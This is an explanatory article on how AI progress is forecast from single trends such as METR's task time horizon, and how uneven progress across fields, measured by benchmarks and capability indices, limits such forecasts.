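# Uneven AI Progress Across Fields and the Limits of Forecasting From a Single Trend

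## How a trend is turned into a predicted date

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster takes measurements of a quantity over several years, finds a regular pattern in its growth, and assumes that the pattern will continue. Many predicted dates in artificial intelligence (AI) come from this method, such as the year in which AI will manage a month-long software project alone. The forecaster usually takes one measure of what AI can do, extends its trend, and reads off the date when it reaches a given level.

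But AI improves faster in some fields than in others. A system can beat most professionals at one kind of work and do badly at another that people find easier. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It raises the questions of how much progress varies between fields and how that variation affects a forecast based on a single trend. The second question is hard to answer without first knowing how forecasters make such a forecast.

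### The four steps

To predict when an event in the world, the *target*, will happen, a forecaster chooses an *indicator*, the measured quantity to extend into the future, and fits a curve to its past values. The forecaster then sets a *threshold*, the value of the indicator at which the target is supposed to happen, and assumes that crossing it brings about the target. Without that assumption, the forecast gives only the date on which the indicator reaches the threshold.

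Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, is the classic case. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). His indicator was the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. He had drawn a line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a history of the prediction. The number had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much over the next ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

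Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so 65,000 components in 1975 implies about 64 in 1965. Moore's text gives 50, which would lead to about 51,000 in 1975, but this difference is small compared with a thousandfold rise. The doubling interval matters far more. In 1975, after looking at newer data, Moore slowed the expected rate to one doubling every two years. That means five doublings in a decade, so the quantity grows 32-fold rather than 1,024-fold.

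Moore extended a trend line to a chosen date and read off the value, while AI forecasters mostly use the same kind of line to find when a chosen value will be reached. Moore also named home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment as targets, but he did not say how many components any of them would need. His curve was precise but only loosely connected to the things people would notice, as is common in trend forecasts.

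### Indicators, doubling times and logarithmic scales

Some indicators of AI progress measure what goes into a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. The usual choice is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Others measure how well the model performs, mostly through *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate far ahead because most of them stop at 100%, and the best models often get close to that ceiling quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often reach this state, called saturation, within two years of release.

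A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. On an ordinary chart, the early values of such a quantity are so close to the bottom that they are unreadable, and the later values rise steeply. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 2, 4, 8 hours) instead of adding the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4 hours). Something that doubles every seven months therefore climbs the same distance every seven months, and its points fall on a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter.

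The same idea gives a formula for the date. If a quantity starts at a value S and doubles every D months, then after t months it stands at S × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

months to wait = D × log2(threshold ÷ S)

The base-2 logarithm, log2, is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to a given number. For example, log2 of 8 is 3 because 1 must double three times to reach 8. The wait is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the time each one takes.

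### METR's time horizon

Staff at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, devised an indicator that suits this formula. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare the weak models of 2019 with the much stronger ones of 2025 on a single scale. No ordinary benchmark allowed this, so they used human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

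The measurement starts with how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer tasks, rated at eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempted most of the tasks while being timed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average suited to values that differ by large multiples. For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

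Next, the models worked as agents on the same tasks, with software that let them run commands and use tools. Each model had about eight tries at each task, and every try counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ, to each model's results:

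probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. The function σ equals one half when its input is zero, which happens when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon five times shorter, at 12 minutes, it should complete about 20% of five-hour tasks, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale.

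A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish sooner; METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

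Kwa and colleagues then plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. In March 2025 they reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The earliest and latest models give roughly the same rate. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and they at first estimated around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. That is a 1,500-fold rise, or about ten and a half doublings in six years, at just under seven months each. In the revised version of the paper, the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

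The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days, so the two lines are almost parallel on a logarithmic chart. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)*, models should reach 80% success on the tasks they now complete with 50% success after two doublings, or about 14 months.

AI time horizons are often compared with Moore's law, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon, unlike a chip's physical components, is a statistical estimate that a better method can change. Their re-analysis suggests that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself. The calculation of the horizons does not use release dates,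 so it did not force the trend into a straight line.

### One forecast worked through

Suppose the horizon was one hour in March 2025. This rounds METR's later estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 56 to 60 minutes depending on the set of tasks. Suppose also that the threshold is 167 hours, or one working month, which Kwa and colleagues chose for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month would exceed human performance at tasks such as founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the background of a job as they do.

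Going from 1 hour to 128 hours takes seven doublings, and reaching 167 hours takes a bit less than half a doubling more. In the formula, log2(167 ÷ 1) is about 7.4. The remaining choice is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Wait for 7.4 doublings | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 52 months | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | about 30 months | late summer 2027 |
| 3.6 months | about 27 months | about June 2027 |

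All three rates have some basis in data. Seven months is the original trend since 2019. Four months is close to the trend since 2023, which METR put at 131 days after enlarging the task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.6 months as the recent rate. Using the fastest rate instead of the slowest makes the predicted date about two years earlier.

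The calculation is simple, but each of its inputs can be disputed, and some errors move the predicted date more than others. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so with a seven-month doubling time a 10% error moves the date by about five months. The calculation takes the logarithm of the starting horizon, so if the true horizon in March 2025 was two hours rather than one, the date moves by exactly one doubling time, however far off the threshold is. Uncertainty about individual horizons therefore matters less than it appears to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the seven-month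 rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The predicted date also depends on whether the forecaster starts from the fitted line or from the latest model. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, gives 2028 for week-long tasks, 2029 for month-long ones and 2031 for year-long ones if the trend continues. Those dates lie on a line that doubles every seven months and passes through one hour in March 2025. But the best model when Fox wrote, Claude Opus 4.6, already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Starting from that estimate in February 2026, with the same doubling time, moves the date for month-long tasks forward to spring 2028. However, the estimate for a single model can be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6,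 which by the same arithmetic puts that date anywhere from about the end of 2026 to early 2029.

The threshold is partly a matter of judgement, because it depends on what is being forecast and can't be determined from the data. Using a working year (2,000 hours) instead of a month adds 3.6 doublings, or about 25 months at the seven-month rate. Requiring 80% reliability on month-long tasks adds 14 to 18 months, because the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

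Kwa and colleagues calculated the date while accounting for noise in their data and got a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They said this interval did not include most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and doubt about whether results on their tasks carry over to real work.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) carefully separates its trend from the outcome it studies, which is whether companies will start using AI to build their own software instead of buying it. The paper uses a doubling time of 129 days to extend the horizon to 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours, and it calls the result an extrapolation, not a forecast that customers will switch. According to the paper, a longer horizon leads to cancelled subscriptions only if people build more software, some of it competes with paid products, and buyers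 then trust it enough to switch, and any of these steps can fail.

How a forecaster words the target can affect the predicted date more than the arithmetic does. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey that collected AI researchers' opinions rather than fitting a trend. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

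The horizon in the worked example is for software and closely related tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or almost four years at seven months per doubling. This assumes that its horizon is growing just as fast.

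## How uneven AI progress is across fields

When AI has a shorter time horizon in another field than in software, the lag stays at a fixed number of months only if both horizons double at the same pace. If AI improves more slowly in that field, the lag grows every year. To apply a trend from one field to another, a forecaster needs to know both how good AI already is in each field and how fast it is improving.

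### Level, rate and reliability

Differences in level are the simplest to handle because they delay a forecast by a fixed amount. Suppose AI has a horizon of one hour in software and two minutes in another field, and both double every four months. The other field is about five doublings, or 20 months, behind, and it will still be 20 months behind when the software horizon reaches a week or a year.

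When AI improves at different rates in two fields, the delay between them keeps growing. Suppose AI has a one-hour horizon in both software and driving, but the software horizon doubles every four months and the driving horizon every 20. After 20 months, the software horizon is 32 hours and the driving horizon is two. The software horizon reaches a working month, 167 hours, after about two and a half years, while the driving horizon takes more than 12 years to get there.

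AI can also be unreliable within a field, completing one task and failing another that a professional would consider much the same. The time horizon averages over such differences. On many two-hour tasks, for example, GPT-5 either succeeded consistently or failed consistently. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks AI will fail has to check all of its work, so two fields with the same horizon may differ a lot in how much work AI can take over.

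AI's abilities were already uneven in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for perception, which people manage without effort. The word "jagged" came from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave a random selection of them access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 typical consulting tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. On another task, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. How hard a task seemed to a person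 was a poor guide to whether GPT-4 would help. Because the researchers selected the task GPT-4 struggled with, the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are in consulting.

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved hard mathematics problems but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

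The size of a rise in a benchmark score depends on how many easy and hard questions the test contains, so comparing percentages across benchmarks doesn't show which field is moving faster. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR avoided this problem by converting scores into time horizons. The paper covers nine existing benchmarks for which models' scores were public and METR could at least roughly estimate how long the tasks take people.

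Kwa and colleagues had run the models on each task themselves, but most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage. Where a benchmark had separate results for easy, medium and hard questions, METR fitted the same S-shaped curve as before, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. A single overall score is not enough to work out both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR had only that score, it assumed the steepness matched the average on its own software tasks and looked for the horizon that would produce the score.

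This assumption can greatly change the estimated horizon. On a hypothetical benchmark where half the tasks take people 5 minutes and half take 80, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 20 minutes however steep the curve is, because 20 is midway between 5 and 80 on a logarithmic scale. For a model that scores 75%, METR's assumed steepness gives a horizon of about 110 minutes, but a curve half as steep gives more than five hours. On its own tasks, METR could compare the shortcut with the full method, and the two estimates differed by less than a factor of two and usually by less than 25%.

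The best models had broadly similar horizons in software, mathematics and science. METR compared graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), contest mathematics, competitive programming and its own software tasks. Horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Mock papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had one of the shortest doubling times, about three months. METR's own tasks fell in the middle, at about four months, so its well-known software trend was not just a product of the tasks it chose.

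Computer use was about two years behind software and mathematics. METR had two benchmarks for it: OSWorld, in which a model operates a desktop computer from images of the screen, and WebArena, in which it uses websites through their underlying code. Horizons on these benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months each. Some of the gap may come from poor tools. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the model had planned the right steps. Misplaced clicks may not explain the weak results on WebArena, though.

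The slowest progress was in driving. METR used reports from owners of Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving, software that drives while a person supervises. It counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. The horizon doubled about every 20 months. A hundredfold improvement would take 11 years at that rate, compared with 20 months at the mock AIME's rate.

But that figure describes only Tesla's product. METR thought that Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo had not published the data needed for a comparison. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. Apollo Go, in China, completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025, 175% more than the year before. These services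 mostly run in areas with good weather, with remote staff on call to take over. Even so, a forecaster who treated Tesla's trend as the trend for all self-driving vehicles would have missed this progress.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This finding concerns the shape of the curve and does not show that AI is improving quickly in every field. Tesla's horizon, for example, grew exponentially but with a long doubling time.

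The finding also leaves out tasks for which the time horizon makes little sense. METR excluded a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of them correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. A longer video doesn't necessarily make a question take more steps, and a person can skip through it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount a client had paid for a job was also a poor measure of its difficulty, since it did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do the job.

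Many of the estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough. Thomas Kwa of METR worked through 28 of the contest mathematics problems himself, and for the competitive programming benchmark he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. If every estimate in a field were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but it would change if the ratio between long and short times were wrong. METR assumed that hard programming problems take five times as long as easy ones. If they took 40 times as long, the horizon would be doubling more than twice as fast. A ratio of 40 would make success fall with task length as it does on METR's own tasks, but METR thought it unlikely and suspected that the hard problems were harder in ways that have little to do with length.

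A more serious weakness is the choice of fields. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and benchmark creators may prefer fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. METR therefore looked for stagnation where it was least likely to find it. Its results are good evidence that software is typical of intellectual tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence about work in general.

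### Catching up and speeding up

METR had data on very few fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields would catch up or stall. One of them, computer use, has since been catching up. According to Stanford HAI, the best AI score on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of the human score. The table compares the best AI scores on OSWorld and three other tests.

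| Test | Best AI score | Human score | Date of AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93% | 81.2% (experts) | 2025 |
| College-level questions with diagrams and tables (MMMU) | 88.2% | 88.6% (best expert) | February 2026 |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 66.3% | about 72% | early 2026 |
| Reading analogue clocks (ClockBench) | 50.6% | 90.1% | March 2026 |

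The table gives only the best model's score on each test, so a single model can be more uneven than the table shows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU, which requires interpreting pictures, but 8.9% on reading clocks. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models. Such gaps can close quickly, as the one on OSWorld did, so a score from March 2026 may not reflect what models can do by the end of the year.

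Progress in software has meanwhile sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a recent doubling time of 3.6 months and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because it was running out of long ones. Even after the expansion described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than the reported rate, but the two need not match because the reported rate describes a trend across models, while this calculation uses only two points, measured on different sets of tasks.

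It is less clear whether other fields have sped up too. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If the speed-up is confined to programming and mathematics, rates of progress have moved further apart since METR's 2025 comparison, and the latest software trend is a worse guide to other fields than the old one was.

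### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on open-ended work relevant to AI research. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems in one task and graded philosophical arguments in another. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none useful, and the models were worse than people at grading the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On coding and optimization tasks in the same report, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

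*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored close to chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

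With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result from August is therefore at the edge of what luck could produce, and the November scores don't prove that newer models have become worse. The test does show a gap between models and people, since 77% is well outside that range, but it can't show how fast the gap is closing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that judgment has stalled. AI is clearly at a lower level in this kind of work, but we know almost nothing about how fast it is improving.

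*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for studying advanced AI, draws on expert interviews, a workshop and a literature review to examine what still kept AI from automating most intellectual work. Most of the experts thought that scaling up current language models could be enough to reach that point, but they still saw weaknesses on tasks whose results are hard to check, on tasks that take people more than a few hours, and in messy surroundings. For example, a vending machine business run by Anthropic's Claude model did not make a profit. AISI also reported that models made confident errors and had no natural way to keep learning on the job. Most of the experts considered a lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming.

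Two of these limits now look out of date. AISI wrote when METR's seven-month doubling time was still the standard figure, and models have since progressed far beyond software tasks of a few hours. On original insight, AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026. A list of weaknesses describes AI at one moment, and forecasters who assume it shows where progress is slow may be wrong.

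### Different results on similar tasks

Planning problems are a good test of reliability because researchers can disguise a problem without changing its solution. One such benchmark, included in Stanford HAI's review, has 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight areas such as stacking blocks and transporting packages. GPT-5 solved 205 of the tasks in their ordinary wording, one more than LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches systematically for a solution. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions to hide what the tasks were about, LAMA's results did not change, but GPT-5's total fell to 152 and that of DeepSeek's R1 model fell from 157 to 93.

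The effect of the scrambling varied a good deal. In block stacking, Google's Gemini solved 28 of the 45 tasks after the scrambling, compared with 21 before. Much of GPT-5's success depended on familiar wording. Its overall score on the ordinary version doesn't show this, and taken alone would suggest that GPT-5 was about as good a planner as LAMA.

After extra training on 5,000 artificial images of clocks, models improved on the styles they had seen but still failed on photographs of real clocks and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Robots show an even larger drop when conditions become less predictable. They succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, a simulated environment for handling objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the move into the real world doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a forecaster who extended the RLBench trend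 would conclude that robots had almost mastered handling objects.

Large differences can also appear within a single job. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching it.

### Measuring jaggedness

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to express unevenness as a number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing a model with people on each task:

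z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how much people differ, so a z of 1 means that the model is ahead of the average person by about as much as people typically differ from that average. Each z is capped at 3 in either direction to keep a single superhuman skill from dominating the results. The z-scores for all the tasks make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of zero.

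The paper's example uses two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, which has 15 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. Human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives the model a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, or 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, with z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. Its index was 0.91, so by this measure its performance was also more even.

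Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method, but the example shows how a ceiling on a test can distort the index. Gemini 2.5 Pro was so close to full marks on the AIME that its z-score could rise by only 0.5, while its z-score on the puzzles could rise by 2.6. Almost any improved model would therefore have looked less jagged. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, whatever its real strengths. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is thus weak evidence that AI is becoming less jagged. Tracking the index over the years would require tests on which the best models are not close to full marks.

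The indices also depend on which people Gemini is compared with. The example uses contestants in a selective mathematics competition for one task and a more ordinary group for the other. Most adults would get almost none of the AIME questions right, so comparing Gemini with adults in general would raise both mathematics z-scores to the cap of 3. The indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3.

The choice of tasks is just as open, and Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to make it. The first is to use psychologists' lists of mental abilities. These have only ten to twenty main categories, so a profile is easy to read, but nobody has established that high scores on them make a model useful at work. The second is to use lists of practical skills, which are closer to actual jobs but can be unmanageably long; one European list has around 14,000 entries. The third is to look at what people already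 use AI for, but this shows AI's effects only after they have happened.

### Is jaggedness only a difference from people?

Morris and colleagues largely accept the objection that a jagged model is simply one that differs from humans. Under their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the average person counts as smooth, even though people's abilities are uneven too. On a scale designed around another kind of mind, humans would look jagged and the model might not.

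The objection is right about differences in level, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. Most events that people want to predict, such as AI doing all of an occupation's work, involve jobs designed around human abilities. If an ordinary employee can do all ten of a job's tasks and AI can do only eight, the other two still need a person, however arbitrary the human standard is. The objection has more force when the target doesn't depend on a human job. For example, predicting when AI will prove a certain theorem doesn't require knowing how well it reads clocks.

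Rates of improvement depend less on which people are timed. If METR had timed beginners who needed three times as long as its professionals for every task, a field's doubling time would be the same. The choice of people affects the rate only if it increases the times for long tasks by a larger factor than the times for short ones, as it would if beginners took twice as long on easy problems and twenty times as long on hard ones. That is possible, but only a very large distortion would turn a doubling time of four months into one of 20 months.

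The disguised planning problems compare a model's results on two versions of the same task, so they don't require a human scale. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when they were disguised.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it could be a passing stage and that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. Whether or not it lasts, their distinction between a model's peaks and its floor, the level it reaches across all skills, matters for forecasts. METR makes the related point that the date when AI takes over a whole area of work will probably depend on the last skills it acquires. Forecasting that date requires the trend for the slowest necessary skill, which often nobody has measured for long.

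## Why some fields advance faster than others

When nobody has measured AI progress in a slow field for long, forecasters have to guess its future from faster fields. The accuracy of that guess depends on why the fields differ. A slow field should eventually follow the fast ones if one general ability drives progress everywhere, but if each field advances only because someone works on it, forecasters can infer little about nursing from a steep trend in software.

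### What the scores have in common

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from the models' ages, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

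Because the rankings agree so well, researchers can summarize them in a capability index, one number for a model's general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the problem resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams. The index handles it with a formula:

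score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them.

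A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. Adding ten to every C and every D would not change the formula's results, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. Two models, A and B, should then score as follows:

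| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ECI 140) | 39% | 25% |
| Model B (ECI 150) | 59% | 72% |

For model B on WeirdML, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.37, and σ(0.37) is 59%. The ten-point capability gap between the models produces a difference of 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other.

In practice, the calculation goes in reverse, from scores to capability. Model B's two scores agree, each implying a capability of about 150. But if a third model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and only 39% on WeirdML, the first score implies a capability of 150 and the second implies 140. No single value of C can reproduce both scores, so the index falls between 140 and 150, and the small errors in both predicted scores reflect the model's unevenness.

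### How much one number explains

The predictions of Ho and colleagues were fairly accurate, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. The index also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85.

Other researchers have calculated the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured about half of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79% for 96 versions of models on 12 benchmarks in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The highest figure, 90%, comes from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers only 19 models and five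 tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. Epoch AI's figure is probably lower in part because its collection also includes video, computer use and games, and a single number captures less of the variation when the tests are more varied.

In people, the equivalent share on intelligence tests is typically 40% to 60%. The share for models is higher partly because they come from different years, and later ones are better at nearly everything. Testing children of different ages together would produce a strong general factor for the same reason. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment and found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6% on a related measure, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero. Models of the same age therefore still differ in something like general ability.

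Some of the variation in scores that the general factor leaves unexplained is noise. Epoch AI found one further pattern, in which some models were good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern was barely stronger than random data would produce. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that showed it most were all versions of Claude. Zhu tested whether such patterns help predict scores on benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work. A plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

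These percentages don't show whether fields advance at the same speed, because the method rescales each benchmark before comparing them. If one score rises steadily by ten points a year and another by one point a year, their correlation is 1 and a single factor explains all the variation.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce these scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all.

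The history of language models supports the view that a general ability underlies their performance across many tasks. Developers trained early models to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text, and the models went on to beat specialized systems at many language tasks. The general factor also extends to tasks without set answers. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, including storytelling, and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in scores. However, formulas produce the scores for 40 of its datasets and may miss much of what a human reader would value. Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as one would expect if a single input improved many abilities at once.

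On the other side, developers are spending heavily on specialized data and training environments for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general training were enough, though specialized training may also improve other skills. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A general factor also doesn't have to come from a general ability. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that their developers optimize for the same known benchmarks. Psychologists have argued since 1916 that people's test scores will correlate if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small skills.

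Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline, but reason enough to check again with more data.

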